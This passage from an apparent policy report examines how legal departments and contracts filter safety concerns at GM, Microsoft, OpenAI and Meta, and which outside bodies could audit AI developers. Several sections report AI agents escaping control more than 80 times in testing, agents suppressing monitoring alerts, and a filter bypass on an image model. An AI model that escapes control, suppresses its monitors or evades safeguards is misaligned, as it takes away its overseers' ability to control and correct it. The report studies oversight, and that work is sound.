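Some of the frankest assessments of the danger from GM's cars were in its legal department's files, where they did not help protect drivers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) records a hearing at which Senator Claire McCaskill listed four warnings from outside lawyers between October 2010 and April 2013 that GM might face punitive damages over the cars. GM's general counsel agreed that the company had received the warnings and that the board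 had not heard of them. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that senior lawyers had known and had not passed the information on. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, notes that Valukas criticised GM's legal department as well as its engineers.

### What it took to find this out

Valukas told the senators that GM gave his firm unrestricted access. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, some for over two days, and collected more than 41 million documents, including copies of top executives' hard drives. It finished in under three months, whereas METR's team had six days at OpenAI.

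Even so, the key discovery came from outside GM. A GM engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, and later told colleagues that he had changed nothing. GM's own investigators spent years working with records that listed the parts as identical. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff took two switches apart and found that they differed.

Valukas worked for GM's board, and critics pointed out that his law firm had advised GM before and that his report cleared the top executives. The Center for Auto Safety objected that he had left out how GM answered NHTSA's requests about fatal crashes under the early-warning rules. That is a serious gap here, because those answers were where GM dealt directly with a reporting duty.

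Outsiders can check only part of the report. GM released it and agreed to hand over the documents it cites, but a federal judge ruled in January 2015 that the lawyers' interview notes could stay secret, according to *Privilege covers lawyer notes from GM ignition switch investigation, district court finds*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. Readers can therefore check Valukas's reading of the bulletin and the slides, but they have to take his word for the evidence about the missing notes, which comes almost entirely from interviews.

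### Microsoft and the deleted letter

No AI company has undergone this kind of investigation into its handling of safety concerns, so the evidence from the industry is mainly individual accounts.

In late 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported what he believed was a way to bypass the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own product. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says his managers sent him to OpenAI, which did not reply. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model, and told his managers about it. In a January 2024 letter quoted by GeekWire, Jones wrote that his manager quickly told him Microsoft's legal department was demanding that he delete the post and would explain why. He deleted it. He said he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month and never received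 one.

OpenAI said that it had investigated and that his technique did not get past its safety systems. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexual images from the Microsoft product (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Microsoft replied, in a statement reproduced by Windows Central, that it had robust internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. According to CNBC, it then blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

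If Jones's account is right, lawyers narrowed the audience for a safety concern by removing a public post. No one has shown that they interfered with his internal reports. A legal department also has an ordinary reason to take down a public description of an unfixed vulnerability. Jones's strongest point is that he never received an explanation, since a lawyer with that reason could have given it in one sentence. The manager's messages would settle much of this, but neither side has published them.

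### Exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause should not have been there. The company then released former staff from the promise.

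That July, according to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action since.

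Contractual silencing is easier to detect than filtering because much of the evidence is in the contracts themselves, and an auditor can read every template in an afternoon. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form used in internal investigations, although the agency knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting. SB 53 similarly bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

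It is harder to measure how much silence such agreements cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Most people would presumably have signed. In June 2024 he and a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. These accounts come from people who chose to speak publicly, so they don't show how many others stayed silent.

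The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr came closer to testing whether confidentiality agreements silence workers. They found that after some American states stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct, workers there posted more negative reviews of their employers online. That suggests the agreements had been suppressing information. But the reviews were anonymous and mostly about working conditions, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much such agreements deter an engineer from raising a concern about a model.

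### Meta's lawyers and research on children

The claims against Meta come closest to the routing and rewording forms of legal filtering. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality research. They said that after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021, lawyers began to screen research on sensitive subjects such as children, and suggested that researchers put work under legal privilege or describe findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager said that adults had propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

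Meta replied that the whistleblowers had used a few examples to create a false story. It said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022, and that any deletion would have been to comply with the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. The law does restrict such data, but it also creates duties for a company that knows it has young users, which gives the company a motive for not finding out. A deleted file alone therefore doesn't show whether the company was complying with the law or avoiding that knowledge.

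In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., hearing the city's separate lawsuit against Meta about harm to teenagers, ruled that the company could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said that nobody had destroyed any research. The ruling is about access to documents, not liability, but it means the allegation no longer rests on one person's account alone. Without the ruling, an auditor would have seen only entries in a list of withheld documents. The US Justice Department has similarly accused Google of training staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

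### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. The NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, published by KJZZ, describes the dispute.

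Balesni said that on his exit call the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and had not been able to get the IT department to remove it.

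OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond the work with the outside evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had investigated thoroughly before firing them. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' open letter. METR declined to comment.

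Both sides agree that the dismissals followed an internal inquiry into how the researchers handled information, but they disagree about whether the inquiry was a pretext. Nobody outside the company has seen the inquiry's findings, and employers often avoid putting the reasons for personnel decisions in writing for fear of lawsuits, so Korbak's verbal explanation is weak evidence in either direction. The access logs for the executive's inbox and the company's treatment of others who broke the same rules would be better evidence. If OpenAI had only warned product staff for similar breaches, the pretext argument would be much stronger.

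The three also said that their dismissal was frightening their former colleagues. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Colleagues could be afraid even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, because they react to what they believe happened. So far this is a prediction by people with a grievance, and nobody has published a measurement. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing its safety teams' flags with its monitors' alerts for September and October.

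The episode also exposes a gap in the law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues with the power to act on it. That list does not include non-profit evaluators, so an employee who speaks frankly to one depends on the employer's terms for protection.

### Security warnings that reached OpenAI's board

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article that The Indian Express carried, that OpenAI staff had been warning the company about weak security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some of them came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

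One warning was that anyone who could read OpenAI's code could see details of many unrelated projects, because the company kept most of its code in one place. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes, and that staff often modified those tools without a security check. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that China could easily study the company's technology. He shared it with some board members after a hacker had got into the company's internal chat.

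OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also learned that a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. This may mean that the company eventually listened, or that it listened only because of the attack.

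On this account, staff wrote their concerns down and the right people read them, so OpenAI could have scored well on a capture rate or an audit of edits. If the five are right, the failure came afterwards, and tracking how long accepted concerns stay unfixed would have caught it. Aschenbrenner's own case is less clear. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that his security memo had played a part, which the company denied.

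### Whether a reporting mandate was the cause

| Case | Kind of case | Legal pressure that may have mattered | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM's bulletin and word list | Legal filtering by rewording | Defect-reporting duty, recalls, lawsuits | Drafts, training slides |
| GM's meetings without notes | Legal filtering by not writing things down | Probably lawsuits | Missing minutes, interviews |
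| GM's outside lawyers' warnings | Concern recorded but not acted on | Lawsuits | Legal files |
| Microsoft's demand to Jones | Possible legal filtering by narrowing the audience | Unknown | Messages from his manager |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Contractual silencing | None needed | Contract templates |
| Meta's research | Legal filtering, if the claims are true | Children's privacy law, lawsuits, leaks | Lawyers' comments on research plans |
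| OpenAI's 2026 dismissals | Alleged retaliation | Unknown | Access logs, treatment of similar breaches |
| OpenAI's security warnings | Concern heard but, staff say, not acted on for years | None apparent | Memos, dates of fixes |

None of these cases shows that a duty to report incidents made staff flag fewer problems. GM's bulletin comes closest, because witnesses linked a deleted word to the regulator and to a possible recall. But the law dates from 1966, so nobody can compare GM's documents from before and after it. GM also feared lawsuits and bad headlines, and would probably have taught staff to write carefully even without the five-day rule. The bulletin supports the narrower claim that when a legal duty depends on a category, some people will avoid words associated with that category.

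Most of the AI cases cannot bear on the question because they happened before California's mandate took effect in January 2026. The October 2026 dismissals came later, but neither side has said they were related to a duty to report.

### What a case can prove

A good case investigation can prove that a practice exists and show how it works. The GM case showed that legal filtering of safety records happens in practice. It also gives auditors specific things to request, such as writing courses, lists of discouraged words, drafts of notices to regulators and the minutes of safety committees. An AI developer whose training materials advise against writing "deceptive" or "loss of control" would need to explain why.

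How common the practice is remains unknown, because cases do not come to light at random. GM's did because people died and a lawyer for one family hired an expert. The AI cases came out because someone was willing to take on an employer, often after leaving or losing the job. This is the same identification problem as with flags:

> known cases = companies that filter × chance that it comes to light

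Two known cases would be consistent with four companies filtering reports, each with a 50% chance of exposure, or with 40 companies, each with a 5% chance. Silence from a developer's staff is just as hard to interpret, because they may have nothing to complain about or may have signed agreements not to speak.

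## Who could collect the measures

Cases of legal filtering come to light by accident. To learn how common it is, somebody would have to collect the same measures every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong. That collector needs access to the escalation records, independence from the company, the trust of its staff and enough knowledge of AI to recognise a serious flag. If a count of missing flags can end up in court, the company has a reason to keep the collector out, and its staff have a reason to say less.

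No candidate does well on all five. The ratings below are judgements based on the laws and contracts in place in November 2026, and several would change if a legislature passed better rules.

| Collector | Access to records | Independence | Staff trust | Knowledge of AI | Risk that data become evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Complete, including privileged files | Low | Mixed | Varies | Moderate |
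| California's emergency services office | Short incident reports | High | Untested | Low | High |
| California's Attorney General | Wide, by subpoena, except privileged files | High | Good among people ready to go outside | Growing | Very high |
| New York's and the EU's AI offices | Documents that they request | High | Untested | Moderate to good | High |
| Statutory auditors | Whatever the law specifies | Moderate if the company pays | Untested | Unknown | Moderate to high |
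| Embedded evaluators | Wide at Anthropic, narrow at OpenAI | Moderate, since the company chooses them | Depends on private interviews | High | Moderate |
| Outside raters | Public documents and company answers | High | Not needed | Good | Low |
| Whistleblower groups | What staff bring them | High | High | Varies | Moderate |
| Insurers | Answers on application forms | High | Low | Low | Moderate |
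| A body modelled on NASA's | What staff send | High | High, once established | Possible to build | Low, if a law protects the reports |

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has a safety reporting system run by an agency that cannot punish anyone. NASA took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from the FAA in 1976 and still runs it. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of cabin crew describes an event on a form with a detachable strip that carries their name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved and send the strip back with a date stamp. After that, NASA has no record of who wrote the report, so a court or an employer cannot obtain the name from NASA.

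The stamped strip also gives the reporter limited immunity. FAA rules bar the agency from using ASRS reports to punish people, except for reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and showed no lack of competence, the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years, and the strip proves that the pilot reported the event within ten days.

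ASRS received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic. Many were copies, because many airlines forward the reports their crews file through company programmes. Forwarding would also be useful at an AI developer. If every flag in the company's formal channel went to an outside body as soon as it was submitted, the original wording would survive any later edit.

NASA warns users of the ASRS database that, as with any voluntary count, the number of reports on a subject does not show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to report. De-identification would also remove the run and the hour, which an auditor needs to match a flag with an event in the logs. A system modeled on ASRS could collect frank accounts of filtering, but nobody could use it to calculate a capture rate.

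It would also be harder to protect people's identities in a small industry. Five developers with 2,000 employees each would produce about 165 reports a year on all subjects at the median hotline rate. A description of an unusual model failure could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even if every name were removed.

The immunity is the hardest part to copy. The FAA could promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it was the agency that suspended licences, but no single agency can protect both an engineer from the employer and the employer from regulators and plaintiffs. Congress or a state legislature would have to bar the use of these reports in court. SB 53 already provides part of the immunity in California by protecting covered employees who disclose a danger to a federal authority, which would presumably include a federal collector without enforcement powers.

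### Boards can read the lawyers' files

A company's legal privilege belongs to the company, so its directors, unlike any outside collector, can normally read what its lawyers wrote without giving up the protection. A board that wanted to know whether findings were ending up only in privileged files could ask to see those files.

Directors also have a legal reason to ask for the measures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no attempt to set up a way to learn about the company's central risks. But shareholders can also demand board minutes, which gives a cautious board a reason to record little in them.

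GM's board had the same access and did not learn of the warnings from outside lawyers until after the recall. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires would help only if they keep the substance of what staff wrote. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned about frightened colleagues in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They also posted the letter on X, which suggests that they did not want to rely on those bodies.

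A board could hire lawyers to run a matching audit and keep the result privileged. This might be the best way for a well-meaning company to find out whether it has a problem, but it would not help a regulator, who would not learn that the audit had taken place.

### California's annual figures and the lawsuit against OpenAI

From 2027, two California offices must each publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated figures. The Office of Emergency Services will cover incident reports, and members of the public can also report incidents to that office. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, will cover disclosures from employees.

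Comparing the two reports could work a little like the nuclear regulator's comparison of internal and external complaints. If the first pair showed no incident reports from developers and six disclosures from employees, the gap would be worth asking about, though the employees may have misread the law or complained about something else. But the figures are anonymised, so a reader could not tell whether the six disclosures came from one developer or several. The emergency office usually deals with fires and earthquakes, so it also has little basis for judging whether a short report left something out.

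The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is much better equipped. He announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's client note *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He can also subpoena records. But the data his office collects are the most likely to become evidence, as OpenAI found in November 2026.

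On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI itself told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents have not been confirmed as attacks on outsiders. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint also draws on what OpenAI had published. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report on the growing difficulty of supervising better models.

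OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, which rest on the state's unfair-competition law and public nuisance. A company can therefore face a suit like this over incidents it had no duty to report under SB 53.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost a defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might use another count, for example the number of people misled. The state also asks for the profits from the alleged misconduct and for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and either could matter far more than the penalties.

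Lawyers at other developers could conclude from the case that a company that doesn't count its losses of control has no record of them to hand over. They could instead conclude that silence is no safer, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that wants more disclosure from the company. Nobody has yet measured which conclusion developers drew. The suit began six weeks before the New York and Illinois laws take effect, so an analyst who finds a change in flagging in early 2027 will struggle to tell whether the suit or the laws caused it.

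### New York, Brussels and the auditors

New York's amended law creates an office for large AI developers in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports. The department has long examined companies' internal records, though in industries it licenses.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to obtain information. It can require a company to hand over documents and can evaluate a model itself, and it runs an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers. It may also be able to read messages that an American regulator could not. In competition cases, the EU's highest court has held that privilege covers a company's communications with independent outside lawyers but not with its in-house lawyers. If the same rule applied under the AI Act, routing a flag through the legal department would not keep it from the AI Office.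 No court seems to have decided this, and American developers would surely contest it. The AI Office can also seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the information it holds is a legal risk to the company.

Illinois will bring in outside auditors from 2028, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act could also provide a basis for audits. The auditors' findings would depend on which tests the law requires. If they only have to check whether a developer followed its published framework, and that framework doesn't cover how staff raise concerns, they could give a clean opinion without reading any staff reports. Soltes found a similar gap in financial audits, where nobody had to check that a company's hotline worked.

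A legal requirement for auditors to compare the first and last versions of a random sample of tickets would make a large difference. If one ticket in twenty had lost an important fact without evidence to justify the removal, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one such ticket. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to accept a convenient explanation.

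In most American federal courts, a company that shows a privileged document to one outsider loses the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it. Even a company with nothing to hide would therefore keep such documents from its auditor.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Embedded evaluators are the only outsiders who already work inside frontier developers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

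Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, whose report appeared in The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

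The fear about trade secrets is reasonable, since details of how a company trained a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's safety. But an observer in the room would make it much harder to detect legal filtering, because an engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator in front of another member of staff that a manager asked her to take a concern off the record.

Evaluators may also soften their own reports. METR and Redwood Research said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from future investigations had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. The people best placed to look for rewording at a developer have therefore experienced a mild form of it. More than 200 researchers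 signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, desks and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes that access as roughly equal to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

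According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, attorney-client material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

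It matters whether METR is barred from seeing privileged material or only from publishing it. A shorter version of the same news report, also on CNA, lists privilege as a ground for redaction, while the fuller version and Infobae's account describe the material as entirely off limits. Both could be true if staff must not share privileged material and METR must not publish any it comes across.

These terms go well beyond what METR had a few years earlier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots without formal arrangements or commitments about access.

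OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which promised "deep access" to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the October dismissals as a reason to drop METR, but it did not. Still, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise.

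Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, has the most detailed comparison and quotes both OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Mowshowitz is a critic of the programme, but the quoted terms are specific enough to judge without relying on his opinion.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's pilots, November |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people from METR | Apollo has six people for four months, Transluce has six weeks |
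| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A fixed scope for each assessor, mainly models' behaviour and the safeguards around it |
| Internal chat | Internal tools much like those of the risk teams | No access to Slack, according to Mowshowitz |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Limited, and Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
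| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Apollo will publish two reports, Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, and Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developer wants) in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

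### Whether either arrangement could find legal filtering

METR's access at Anthropic might be enough to detect some legal filtering. If six people can read chat and tickets as employees do, they can make many of the comparisons that an audit of escalation records needs. Anthropic's terms let METR publish what it finds about incidents and practices, so nothing obvious stops METR from reporting a pattern of filtering.

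It is less clear whether anyone will collect the measures. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, listed on METR's website, cover misalignment in high-stakes settings and the risks of automated research, both of which are questions about models. Neither company has announced a study of how staff concerns become records.

Employee-level access also limits METR to what an employee's account can see. A private channel that excludes most staff will usually exclude METR too, so restricting a flag to that channel hides it from the evaluators as well as from colleagues. Whether METR can see reports in the anonymous channel or earlier versions of an edited ticket does not seem to be public.

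Checking flags takes much less work than auditing a whole frontier laboratory. Reading 200 tickets at half an hour each takes 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks for one person. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and he is probably right about the laboratory as a whole.

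Excluding privileged records distorts the measures most. Suppose staff raise 100 flags in a quarter. Eight of them lose an important fact in editing, and the investigation of another 12 moves entirely into the lawyers' files, leaving 88 in the ordinary records. An evaluator who sees only those 88 would report that 8 of them, or 9 per cent, showed signs of filtering. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on how many of the 12 went to the lawyers for a good reason. If the company told the evaluator that 12 flags had moved, without revealing their contents, the evaluator could at least publish that range. Disclosing the count would probably not waive the company's privilege, because parties to ordinary lawsuits already give more detail in their lists of withheld documents.

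Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. US law lets a bank give privileged documents to its federal supervisor without waiving the privilege against anyone else. A company that gives such documents to METR does not have that protection, so even a very open developer has good reason to refuse. Congress could extend the rule to AI assessors. Bank examiners also have legal authority to back their requests, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

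OpenAI's pilots look much too narrow to detect filtering. Without access to Slack, an assessor would not see most flags as people first wrote them. The attestation rule is also a problem, because the most useful evidence would often be something a staff member said. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her manager asked her to phone instead of writing. There may be no document to confirm this, since the call was meant to avoid creating one. Apollo could then publish her remark only if OpenAI attested to it, in effect confirming evidence against itself. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, so repeated refusals would also be informative.

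The METR pilot supplies half of what a matching audit needs. METR will see the monitoring records for OpenAI's largest training run, which will give it a list of events to check. If OpenAI also supplied the tickets and messages its staff wrote about that run, METR could work out what share of the events anyone had flagged. The list would be far better than none, but it would be incomplete, since a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system when they spent three weeks attacking it in 2026.

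At both companies, staff would need to believe that they could talk to an evaluator safely. The October dismissals and SB 53's lack of protection for staff who talk to non-profit evaluators make that harder to believe. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to siloed within METR, for information such as its access to unreleased models and its relationships with developers. Engineers would want to know that their names were protected at least as well as information about the models.

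### Scores based on documents

Outside raters don't need anyone's permission, because they work from published policies and what companies choose to tell them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, grades developers on safety partly through a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by naming the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and another firm. A rater could check that answer by asking any of them, but would have nobody outside the company to ask whether lawyers had reworded a concern.

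Raters can still score some important things, such as whether a developer has published its whistleblowing policy, whether that policy allows anonymous reports, and whether it covers contractors and conversations with outside evaluators. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only developer the institute graded that had published its policy in full. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve companies' published safety frameworks on criteria that included speak-up culture. A good mark on such a criterion means that the company wrote something sensible about speaking up, so GM's unwritten rule against taking notes would not have lowered its mark.

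A rater could get more from the same method by asking for numbers. If a developer published its flags per 100 staff, the share still open after 60 days and the results of its speak-up survey, outsiders could compare them with the next year's figures. Refusing three years running would also be some evidence that the numbers are bad, although a cautious legal department might refuse even if they were good.

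Unlike raters, whistleblower groups such as AIWI have people who will talk to them. They can't estimate how common a practice is from their own case files, but they would be well placed to run the survey of former employees described earlier, because leavers may trust them more than the company or a state. A court could also order a group to hand over its notes as evidence unless some legal protection applies. Groups can use privilege to protect the person who raised the concern by routing the first conversation through a lawyer acting for the employee.

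### Insurers

An insurer could ask for an audit of flags before setting a price. Companies also have an unusual reason to be frank with insurers. Applications for liability cover commonly ask whether anyone at the company knows of circumstances that could lead to a claim, and an insurer may be able to cancel the policy if the answer was false. A developer that didn't disclose a sandbox escape could therefore be uninsured against a resulting lawsuit.

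Premiums can also discourage reporting. If they rise with the number of reported incidents, staff and managers face the kind of pressure that kept accidents out of Network Rail's accident books. To get honest figures, an insurer would have to charge less to developers with good reporting systems, regardless of how many reports those systems produced. Insurers also have few past claims against AI developers on which to base their calculations, and no obvious expertise in judging whether an engineer's phrase "disguised traffic" should have stayed in the ticket.

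### If a federal law replaced the state laws

Several of these collectors exist only because states created them, and Congress could remove them through pre-emption, the rule by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed that AI safety advocates accept broad pre-emption of state AI laws in return for federal regulation of frontier models.

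Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that such a deal could not pass the Senate and would alienate the advocates' allies. He preferred a narrower deal in which Congress would pass a frontier safety law, with transparency rules and formal authority for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and pre-empt the states only on those issues. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that Congress left pre-emption out of that year's defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

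Hashim's version could still displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, because they cover frontier safety. Unless the federal law included the same provisions, the anonymous channels, the monthly updates to people who file reports and the annual state figures could all disappear. A federal law might also improve on the state laws by using CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements and can't fine anyone, so its role is closer to NASA's than to a state attorney general's. If Congress sent CAISI the incident reports and barred their use in enforcement, the country would have something like ASRS for AI.

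Pre-emption would also provide a useful test, if somebody had been collecting the measures beforehand. If the share of log events that staff flag fell when the New York deadline began and recovered after Congress removed it, that would be much better evidence that the mandate caused the fall than the fall alone. If the share did not recover, the likelier cause would be fear of lawsuits, which would remain whatever Congress did about reporting.

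## How a developer could game the measures

Once a regulator, a board or a journalist reads these measures, people inside the company have a reason to make them look good. No AI developer is known to have gamed such measures, mainly because hardly anyone collects them yet. The evidence of gaming comes from factories, hospitals and nuclear sites.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually shorten Goodhart's law to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, a related argument that the American psychologist Donald Campbell made at about the same time, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts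 the work it describes. One of his examples was police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some put off recording a complaint until they had solved it.

A high number of flags per 100 staff is a fairly good sign today because nobody is trying to produce one. If regulators praised companies for it, managers would ask for more flags, and the number could rise without staff becoming any more candid, as Goodhart's law predicts. Triage staff would also have to read hundreds of trivial tickets and might miss a serious one, which is the kind of harm Campbell's law predicts.

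A number can go wrong for three reasons:

- Deliberate manipulation, when someone enters or alters a record knowing that it is false.
- Managers responding to targets, when a manager changes how people do or count the work because the target rewards it.
- Staff adapting on their own, when people pick up a habit that makes the number look better, without an instruction and often without thinking of it as cheating.

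Deliberate manipulation and mistaken habit need different remedies. The threat of a fine may deter a manipulator, but it won't correct a habit that staff believe is the rule.

### Prizes for a year without injuries

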